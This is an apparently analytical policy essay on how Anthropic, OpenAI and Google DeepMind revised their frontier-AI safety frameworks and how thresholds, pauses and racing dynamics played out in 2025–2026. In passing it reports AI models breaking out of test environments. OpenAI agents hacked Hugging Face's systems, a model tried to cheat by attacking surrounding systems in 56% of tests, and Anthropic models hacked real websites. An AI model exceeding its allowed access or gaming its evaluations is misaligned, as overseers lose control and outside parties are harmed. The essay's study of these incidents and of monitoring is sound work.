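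GovAI answers the argument about slow governments by saying that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for it. Political will also depends partly on what leading companies tell the public. In November 2026, nine months after Anthropic withdrew the promise, Amodei proposed legislation with mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and limits on the speed of AI development.

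### Did people rely on the promise?

Many critics accepted that the old policy was unworkable. Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had nevertheless broken promises people had relied on, and that this would make the company harder to trust. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka thought Anthropic was right to abandon the policy but should never have published it, and should be held accountable for breaking its word.

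Their evidence is mostly what Anthropic's employees told people. Habryka said that employees had assured him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company "to a mast". In an earlier online discussion, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy made the conditions clear, not that Anthropic would never change them.

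Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic Mowshowitz quotes, claimed that this impression had helped Anthropic to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that the RSP had played some role in recruitment and that staff, including himself, had shown poor judgement in making the commitments sound so firm. But he rejected the point about regulation, because the company had hoped that governments would turn successful voluntary commitments into law.

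Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that version 3.0 was a U-turn and said it made no sense to bind the company while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also says in its defence that it always reserved the right to revise the policy. The text did include that right, but most people would expect a company to use it to adjust the safeguards, not to remove the duty to stop when they were missing. GovAI also concluded that Anthropic had given the impression of a binding commitment and had failed to correct it.

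Karnofsky objected that people treated any loosening of the RSP as dishonourable, which made mistakes harder to fix. Mowshowitz replied that anger at such changes was the only thing enforcing the commitments. Both have a point, because condemning every loosening will discourage both honest corrections and relaxations made for convenience.

The old policy could also provide a warning of danger, whether or not the company actually paused. Chris Painter of METR warned that without a clear point at which development must stop, danger could rise slowly and never set off an alarm. Risk Reports might provide such a warning, but GovAI doubts that a report admitting unacceptable risk would cause as much public reaction as a pause.

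GovAI was at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive after studying it. In its view, Anthropic could keep its promise to pause and fall behind, keep it and rely on an escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. GovAI preferred the third option because an escape clause would tempt the company to understate how much danger its own models added. It had also doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, so it saw dropping the promise as a smaller loss than other critics did.

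But it criticised Anthropic for putting so little in the promise's place. The company sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. It could easily have promised a minimum level of staffing or spending for the Roadmap, or required the board to approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability. Competition is a weak explanation for leaving out such promises, because they would barely slow Anthropic down. In a second post, Mowshowitz called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

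Mowshowitz also said he would publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run is a partial test. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had raised the safety and security standards it required before training and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. But six weeks is probably too short to count as the pause Mowshowitz had in mind, and Anthropic chose both the standards and the date.

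### How do OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's revisions compare?

OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework in April 2025. The new version reduced four risk levels to two, High and Critical, and added a clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements if rivals are less careful. OpenAI also began tracking persuasion less closely.

Google DeepMind took the opposite approach to a similar danger in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The threshold covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had access to much the same research, so the difference probably comes from their criteria. OpenAI's criteria require harm that is immediate or impossible to remedy, and the effects of persuasion are usually gradual.

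Google DeepMind had also revised its framework in February 2025, when it recommended a security level for each threshold and added a section on models that might deceive their overseers. It warned that whether it adopted the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures. When Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry a year later, it therefore departed less from industry practice than the reaction suggested.

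OpenAI's August 2026 rewrite is harder to classify. It would be a repair if it supplied the standard for Critical safeguards, which OpenAI needed but had never written. But it would be a relaxation if it let the company continue on weaker terms than before. OpenAI announced it when Astra might already have reached a Critical level, a particularly bad time to loosen a threshold.

### Telling corrections from relaxations

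Anthropic's main changes can be sorted by what the company knew when it made them.

| Change | Circumstances | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for self-copying becomes a checkpoint (October 2024) | Anthropic decides the abilities are less dangerous than it assumed | Correction |
| Testing interval doubles (October 2024) | Anthropic has just missed the shorter one | Correction and relaxation |
| ASL-3 security excludes more insiders (May 2025) | Anthropic activates ASL-3 the same month | Relaxation near a limit |
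| AI R&D-4 disappears (February 2026) | Anthropic finds it hard to rule out that models have reached it | Relaxation near a limit |
| State-level security becomes a recommendation (February 2026) | Anthropic's leaders think models may require it within two years | Relaxation near a limit |
| "Doubling progress" refers to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity (April 2026) | Readers find the wording ambiguous | Clarification |
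| Steady progress does not meet the AI R&D threshold (July 2026) | Anthropic meets the threshold four months later | Clarification that narrows the threshold |

The July change, in version 3.4, clarified the rule but also arguably loosened it. Suppose effective compute used to grow ninefold a year but would now grow only threefold without AI's help. If AI restores ninefold growth, it has doubled the pace, because threefold growth would take two years to reach ninefold. Before July, a reader could reasonably have thought that this met the threshold. Version 3.4 makes clear that it does not, because growth must also be twice as fast as the old pace, or 81-fold a year.

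Anthropic had a reason to narrow the wording, because the threshold is supposed to detect AI progress that feeds on itself, and if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may continue at the same speed. The narrower wording also did not protect the company for long, since it declared the threshold met in November. The timing was still awkward, because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect, had already crossed the threshold.

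Four of the changes in the table relaxed a rule that Anthropic had just failed to meet or expected to face soon: the testing interval, the insider exclusion, AI R&D-4 and state-level security. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks that the changes weren't honest corrections. A company that starts with deliberately cautious rules should expect to loosen more of them than it tightens as it learns. If four in five honest corrections loosen a rule, the chance that four in a row would do so is 41%, compared with one in sixteen if loosening and tightening were equally likely. These four changes also stand out because they look suspicious, which weakens the evidence further.

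Outsiders can learn more about a revision by asking whether the stated reason depends on new evidence. Anthropic's view that self-copying was less dangerous than it had feared came from a year of thinking about the threat. Its argument that few employees could steal a model required no new discovery, so it does not explain why the change came in the month that ASL-3 took effect. Outsiders can also ask what the old rule would have required of the company's current models. The change is probably harmless if the old rule would have required nothing, but the company should have to justify the change more fully if the rule would have required a delay or a costly safeguard.

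Anthropic makes some of this checking possible. Its log gives reasons, and its August 2026 Risk Report lists the changes since the previous report. Its updates page links to marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for the larger revisions, 2.0, 2.1 and 3.0. The log entry for version 3.0 only calls it a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the announcement. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, but Anthropic could have listed each old commitment and said what happened to it.

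Anthropic can change its policy without outside approval. Its board must consult the Trust, but the Trust has no veto. This procedure dates back at least to version 2.0. Anthropic may also publish a new version on the day it takes effect, without advance notice. Thomas said that discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely accessible to staff by January 2025, thirteen months before it appeared. Anthropic could have asked outsiders for comments during that time, when its models were further from the thresholds it later removed.

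## What happened when models approached or reached a threshold?

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter filters and security, called ASL-3 safeguards, as a precaution. It had not established that the model had crossed the biology threshold that called for them, but its policy required it to show that the model was far enough below the threshold, and it could no longer do so.

The burden of proof matters most when a company is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has. If its rule requires safeguards only once it is 95% sure of a crossing, it doesn't have to add them. If the rule requires safeguards unless it is 95% sure that the model is below the threshold, it has to add them, as it would at any probability of a crossing above 5%.

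OpenAI was in a similar position two months later with ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as High in biology. The agent answered four of ten hard questions correctly, compared with 1.5 for the earlier model o3, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. It also avoided an error common among earlier models in a test about acquiring pathogens, but did about as well as o3 on other tests. Experts thought it could help users considerably, particularly those who already had laboratory experience. OpenAI's High threshold is about novices, so this evidence did not quite match it. OpenAI activated the safeguards anyway, and sent all biology prompts for closer scrutiny before the agent answered.

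### What could the biology tests settle?

Anthropic's quick biology tests had become inconclusive by February 2026. A model that passes them may not be dangerous, because answering questions about a virus is different from helping a beginner grow one.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

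A trial of this size can rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one. Suppose half the novices use AI, and 10% of novices can complete the tasks without it. If AI doubled that share to 20%, the trial would detect a significant difference only about 40% of the time. If AI enabled one extra novice in a hundred, there would be a 47% chance that the 76 or so people using it included no such novice. OpenAI does not specify in its definition of High how many novices a model must help, so even a much larger trial might not show whether a model had crossed the threshold.

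The trial's results also came late. Hong and colleagues published their findings about models from the previous summer in February 2026. Anthropic first had models of its much stronger Mythos class in the same month as that publication, according to Dario Amodei's reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints. Amodei also mentioned "concerning results" from trials of how much AI helps with biology, and said Anthropic had blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. The evidence was therefore mixed, and a company could have used it to defend either decision.

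Amodei also said that a safeguard filter that misses almost no dangerous requests will block many harmless ones, and that months of work had not fixed this. Biologists joke about how restrictive Anthropic's filters are, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. Amodei, who trained as a biologist, called this "very painful" but said the company would keep the filters.

A capability threshold had led Anthropic to install strict chemical and biological filters. In August 2026 the company disclosed a gap in them that it had failed to notice for eleven months, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It then retroactively raised its February estimate of the risk posed by known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

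### OpenAI's first Critical model

In cybersecurity, an accident and then a threshold interrupted the development of a model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated took part in the attack. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The pause lasted two weeks and covered its latest models intended for release.

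OpenAI then tested Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in the attack. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, and announced this the next day. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and restricted the model's access to networks and tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its framework required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

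On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, a rating it had never given before. The model had scored 100% on a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have been trained on some of the answers, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, Astra also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

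This evidence is much clearer than the evidence in biology, because an attack either works on the target computer or does not, and OpenAI can try it without hurting anyone. Applying the threshold still required judgement, since it refers to "many" well-defended systems and OpenAI described only a few. But an outside expert could at least repeat the tests.

The standard for safeguards was much less definite, because OpenAI had never specified the protections a Critical model needs before development can continue. In August it stopped work that did not meet its new controls and allowed the rest to continue. This was consistent with the framework if the new controls counted as the missing specification, but OpenAI alone decided that they did. It restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, and on 1 September, 25 days after first raising the alarm, it judged Astra's safeguards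 good enough for release.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that those 25 days caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and that a significant number of tasks were still on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, and warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including by people defending their own systems.

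The threshold accounts for only part of this. The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI held back its largest training run because of both the attack and Astra's results. OpenAI specifically connects one measure to its 7 August finding, the extension of monitoring from training and evaluation to every use of Astra with tools. It also said it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework.

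The attack also exposed a weakness in thresholds based on capability. OpenAI had rated Sol as High, not Critical, so the framework's strictest requirements did not apply to it. OpenAI later ran simulated tests in which a model could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra, which was better at hacking, never did. A threshold that measures only capability would rank Astra as more dangerous, although Sol was more likely to misbehave.

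Anthropic had a similar problem with its tests. Mowshowitz reports that its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation, and that they hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI led it to review old records. It later raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

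### When did AI research double its pace?

Early in February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old AI R&D-4 threshold. In a Risk Report published later that month, it argued, partly from a survey of its own staff, that the chance of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence. The sample was too small, the answers were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating a key field of research. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

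By the next Risk Report, in August, the main concern was the acceleration of AI research. The remaining threshold is reached if the pace of progress doubles and AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. Anthropic treats this as an early warning. It is more worried that AI research will speed itself up until effective compute grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold in a year.

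The August report covered models up to 15 July, and its public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Anthropic was less confident than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). On a newer test, models had to diagnose problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved. An unreleased model called Model 2 solved 62.8% of them, up from 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

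METR also read the private version, which was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but readers of the public report could not have known how close Anthropic was to its threshold.

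METR published this review on 5 November together with a larger study of Anthropic's research, for which it spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. One of its main measures was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress in the preceding year and a half.

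| Evidence up to | Source | Pace relative to earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Anthropic's public report | Less than 2 |
| 15 July | METR, using the private report | 1.97 |
| October | METR, using test scores | 1.9 (range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| October | METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

The range of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only uncertainty about each model's score. Under other assumptions about how difficult the tests are, METR's estimate could be as low as 1.1 or as high as 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

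Including unreleased models also raised the estimated speed-up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's study, and about 1.7 in another model's safety document. Adding the newest internal models brought the figure to about 1.9. Someone who saw only Anthropic's public releases might have thought the pace had hardly changed.

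In informal polls, staff using the best internal model reported much larger gains, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. But the company's models do not improve 12 times as fast, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up instead of two days may still have to wait for a training run.

### Why is the date of the crossing uncertain?

Most evidence about the pace of progress lags behind the change it measures. Suppose the pace of research doubles overnight, and a company measures progress over the previous twelve months. After three months, the measured pace is only 1.25 times the old one, because nine of the twelve months came before the change. It reaches 1.5 times the old pace after six months and twice the old pace after a year. If turning research into a model that the company can test also takes three months, the measured pace doubles only after fifteen months.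 A shorter period would reveal the change sooner, but it would contain fewer models, so one unusually good or bad model could distort the result.

The company must also decide what to compare the new pace with. METR warned that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Anthropic's policy also compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI. METR thought AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. If the pace had doubled from 1 to 2, it would therefore have been about 1.2 without AI, and 2 is only 1.67 times 1.2. To count as doubled by AI, the pace would have to reach 2.4, which is within METR's range of plausible values. Small changes in these assumptions can move the date when the threshold is crossed by months.

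METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but according to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' October findings and thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November the company determined that it had met the threshold. The plausible dates for the crossing therefore span almost four months.

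The two November statements are compatible, because the policy lets Anthropic count an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Anthropic's view changed quickly across successive versions of its share prospectus. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold.

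Forecasts let Anthropic act before lagging evidence arrives, but they are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and the forecasts were among the missing material. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, in remarks quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), by saying that the details would show other developers how to go faster.

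That is a reasonable concern about techniques and data, but it is a weaker reason to withhold a forecast of the overall pace, because a rival would learn little from the forecast about how to match that pace. McCandlish promised a further report on Anthropic's position under its policy.

The policy did not require Anthropic to pause when it reached the threshold. It listed four things that the company planned to have done by then:

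- start and complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats from people or models
- assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings
- become better at finding ways around its own filters than all the outsiders in its reward programme

Anthropic finished the last of these in October, by its own assessment. In August, Mowshowitz thought the company was not close to completing all four and that they would not be enough anyway. In the November prospectus, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

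The uncertainty about the crossing date mattered little to Anthropic because the consequences were mild. A crossing in July would have meant finishing the same projects four months sooner. If the threshold had still triggered a pause, those four months would have mattered a great deal to the company, and choosing a baseline honestly would have been much harder.

### Restraint that no threshold required

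In 2026, Anthropic delayed the general release of its first Mythos-class models even though it had no cyber threshold that required it to wait. It had the models in February but waited until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime, it gave a limited group of partners access so that they could strengthen their defences.

Amodei said that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead, and that many companies secured their systems in that time. He was defending his own record, so his account is not independent evidence. Mowshowitz accepted that the decisions Amodei listed had been costly, but thought that other legitimate considerations, not always visible to the public, had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

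Some models go unreleased for reasons other than restraint. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. It first gave Model 2 a limited internal trial as a precaution, but staff were soon using it heavily to write code and generate data. Keeping such a model inside the company protects the public from misuse, but it does not slow AI research and may give the company a private advantage.

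On 30 November Amodei announced a broader set of measures. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes AI more capable. Staff could still use the model for safety and security work once the company had cleared it for internal use.

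Mathur adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security before reassigning more than 100 others. It had built restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

He considered six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. The 14-day wait is more modest. Amodei has proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days for significantly more capable models, so Anthropic is voluntarily waiting about a sixth to a quarter as long as he thinks every developer should have to.

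The policy did not require Anthropic to take the November measures. In April the company had added a sentence to the policy confirming that it could pause development when no rule required it. But it announced the delay only 20 days after declaring that it had met its AI research threshold, and much of the work it planned for those six weeks overlapped with the four items in the policy. Meeting the threshold may have influenced the decision by making managers aware of how fast research was moving.

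### Did the thresholds make a difference?

The strongest evidence that thresholds produce safeguards comes from biological risk. Anthropic and OpenAI both installed costly protections when a model came close to a written threshold, before they had proof that it had reached it. Anthropic credits its policy with improving its filters, but when Amodei explained those filters to Calvin, he mentioned trial results and attempted misuse, not the policy. Transformer quotes Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, as saying it would be "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without such protections. People who hold that view might have insisted on safeguards without a threshold.

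About a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, xAI released Grok 4 without any safety information, and outside testers found that the model would give detailed instructions for making two nerve agents. This contrast suggests that the kind of company making the decision matters, but it does not isolate the effect of a threshold. The companies differed in many ways, including how much their leaders seemed to care about these risks, and a company that cares more is also more likely to write a strict policy and follow it.

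Cybersecurity offers a closer comparison. OpenAI had a cyber threshold and Anthropic did not, yet both held back a model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic restricted Mythos for about four months, while OpenAI cleared Astra for release after 25 days. By this measure, discretion produced at least as much restraint as a threshold, but the circumstances were different. OpenAI acted months later, when defenders had had time to repair their systems, and it had just hardened its own systems after the Hugging Face attack. It also kept limits on Astra's most advanced hacking features after clearing the model.

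OpenAI's threshold gave staff a definite question to answer, and the company made its uncertain answer public within a day. Anthropic, which relied on discretion, gave outsiders no equivalent warning of when to expect restraint.

Discretion also looks better than it should because outsiders see only some of the cases. A company has good reason to announce that it is holding a model back, but if its managers consider a delay and decide against it, the company has broken no promise and outsiders usually hear nothing. Written thresholds make at least some failures visible, so their record looks worse by comparison.

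Even the visible successes are weak evidence that thresholds influence companies. Suppose a safety-minded company would install good safeguards 70% of the time without a threshold, and 90% of the time if a threshold influenced it. Someone who starts out 50% confident that thresholds have any influence should be only 56% confident after seeing one success, and 68% confident after three in a row.

Mowshowitz expects both companies to change a threshold or find a way to ignore it if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless. He also expects them to act if a model seemed dangerous, even if it hadn't crossed a threshold. But he thinks they should keep to a threshold even when it seems not to apply, because companies in a hurry to release a model are good at finding reasons why it doesn't apply.

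A developer could provide better evidence about its own conduct. Before running a decisive test, its managers could record what they would do at each possible result if no policy existed, and give the record to an outside reviewer, who could later compare it with what the company did. The managers' answers would not be entirely honest because they would know someone would read them, but the record would be a better comparison than anything available now.

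## Does one developer's restraint help if rivals do not match it?

A developer that adopts a capability threshold commits itself to do less, at least until its safeguards are ready, and its rivals may respond by doing more. This differs from building a factory early, which commits a firm to produce more.

In the same duopoly as before, but without shocks to demand, the margin (price minus unit cost) is 12 minus total output, and each firm produces 4 units and earns 16. If one firm publicly caps its output at 3, its rival does best by producing half of 12 − 3, or 4.5. Total output is then 7.5 and the margin is 4.5, so the capped firm earns 3 × 4.5 = 13.5 and the rival earns 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25. If both firms cap at 3, the margin is 6 and each earns 18, more than the 16 they earned without caps. But either firm could then earn 20.25 by raising its output to 4.5 while the other stayed at 3.

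The lone cap still reduces total output, from 8 to 7.5, because the rival replaces only half of what the capped firm gives up. If every unit does the same harm, total harm falls by half as much as it would have if the rival had not responded. If the rival's units are more than twice as harmful as the capped firm's, total harm rises. If harm depends only on the larger firm's output, the cap increases harm even when the rival is just as careful, because that output rises from 4 to 4.5.

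Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer introduced the terms "strategic substitutes" and "strategic complements" in 1985. Two firms' choices are substitutes if one firm doing more makes the other want to do less, as with output here, and complements if it makes the other want to do more. Prices are usually complements, because a shop can charge more when the shop next door does.

When one developer spends more on safety, its rival could respond by spending either more or less. Suppose each developer's best level of spending is 2 plus half of its rival's. Both then spend 4, and if one commits to 6, the other rises to 5. If the best level is instead 6 minus half of the rival's, both again start at 4, but when one commits to 6, the other cuts back to 3. Much of the disagreement about unilateral restraint is over which case describes AI.

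### When would two firms slow down together?

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-maximising AI firms would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each firm chooses a speed between zero (a pause) and one (a race) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. The level of capability the world can handle safely also rises, at a fixed speed g that is below one.

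There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below the safe level. Once it exceeds that level, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk stays constant or grows as the firm moves further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls as its rival's capability rises, though less steeply.

In the simplest case, the risk is constant above the safe level. Let α be the yearly rate at which full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit, and β the rate at which a rival's full-speed progress lowers it. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β) a year. When the yearly risk is below this difference, both firms gain more from racing than from keeping pace with safety, so neither would stick to a slower speed.

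The upper cutoff comes from the case of a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races. By briefly slowing to the speed of safety, the firm gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth and avoids the risk. When the risk exceeds that amount, the firm is better off slowing down even though the rival keeps racing, so endless racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

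Suppose α is 30% and β is 10%. The table shows how the outcome depends on the yearly risk of disaster and the speed of safety progress.

| Speed of safety progress | Only racing | Racing or pacing | Only pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of full speed | Risk below 16% | 16% to 24% | Above 24% |
| 50% of full speed | Risk below 10% | 10% to 15% | Above 15% |
| 80% of full speed | Risk below 4% | 4% to 6% | Above 6% |

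If safety moves at half speed and the risk of disaster is 9% a year, the firms in this example still race, even though the chance of disaster within five years is 36%. They do so because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about harm to everyone else.

In the middle column, both firms would earn more by pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. The width of this range is (1 − g)β, so it is widest when rivals do each other the most damage. A firm can't bring about the better outcome just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows until its rival catches up, and the rival keeps racing. The leader ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, and the world is safe only until the lead is gone. The safety would have been permanent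 if the rival had also slowed down after catching up. If the firm that is behind paused while the leader continued, the risk wouldn't fall, because it depends on the most capable firm.

Faster safety progress and higher risk both favour pacing. Patience does too if risk grows with the gap, because patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later stages of a race. But when risk is proportional to the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances at almost full speed.

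The leader may also prefer to keep racing if capability is already far above the safe level, because a pause would leave it exposed to danger for a long time while safety caught up. This is an argument for agreeing on restraint early, before capability gets that far ahead.

### Why do hidden models make pacing harder?

In the analysis so far, the firms can see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a fixed delay between developing a capability internally and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the capability. A firm can then race in secret, and by the time its rival notices and speeds up, the first firm has a lead that the rival cannot close.

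With safety at half speed, a discount rate of 30% a year and the same values of α and β, the longest delay at which pacing can be sustained depends heavily on the annual risk. It is about six months at a risk of 10.5%, about thirteen months at 11%, and more than two years at 12%. Below 10% any delay is too long, and from 15% upwards pacing can be sustained however long the delay is. For comparison, Anthropic kept its first Mythos-class models from general release for about four months.

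A firm can gain by letting outsiders see its internal progress, because its rival then has less reason to suspect it of racing in secret. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that this visibility could come from embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access to its research.

Their analysis makes strong assumptions: there are only two firms, both know where the safe level is, and development has no direct cost. In the version with hidden models, a model creates no risk until the firm deploys it, whereas one of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. The analysis also assumes that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. A pause would help more than this implies if it let staff move to safety research, but it could slow that research if the work required access to the most capable models. In the analysis, neither firm is more careless than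 the other, so it cannot show what happens when a careful developer gives up its lead to a reckless one.

### Does a lone pause hand the lead to someone careless?

The possibility that rivals would not match its restraint was central to Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that if one developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

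If one developer paused, the lead would go first to its closest rival, which is not necessarily the least careful developer. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier. If so, a pause at Anthropic would first benefit OpenAI, which has its own safety framework and stopped some of its own training in August. A long pause, however, would also give less careful companies time to catch up.

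OpenAI's August pause is the best test so far. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company also moved resources towards safety. Its main rival, Anthropic, did not stop, and finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Alberto still counted OpenAI among the two leaders in September, after the pause had ended. OpenAI evidently kept its position despite a few weeks of restraint, but a single case can't show what effect a three-month pause would have had.

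Short pauses may do little to set a developer back partly because they achieve little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continued. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research looked more useful, because it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress.

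The same question arises between countries. ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, examined what would happen if all the leading American developers slowed down. It estimates that Chinese models are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if Chinese developers could not learn from American work. These developers train on American models' answers, buy the same specialised data later at a lower price, and copy methods that others have already shown to work.

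A developer that learns from the leader's models slows down when the leader does. If American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from them, so the gap might barely change. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power to reduce the lead more, but probably not eliminate it. It relies on an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that American developers have about 16 times as much AI computing power and that this alone should put them 13 months ahead. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same amount of time, each adds about 3.25 months. American companies that gave up half their compute would then lose roughly three months of their lead.

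These estimates are rough because there is little evidence about how much Chinese developers gain by copying. American companies are also trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new protections have cut the data that others harvest from its models by 90% to 99%. If such protections last, the American lead should grow, but Chinese developers would also depend less on American releases, so delaying those releases would slow them less.

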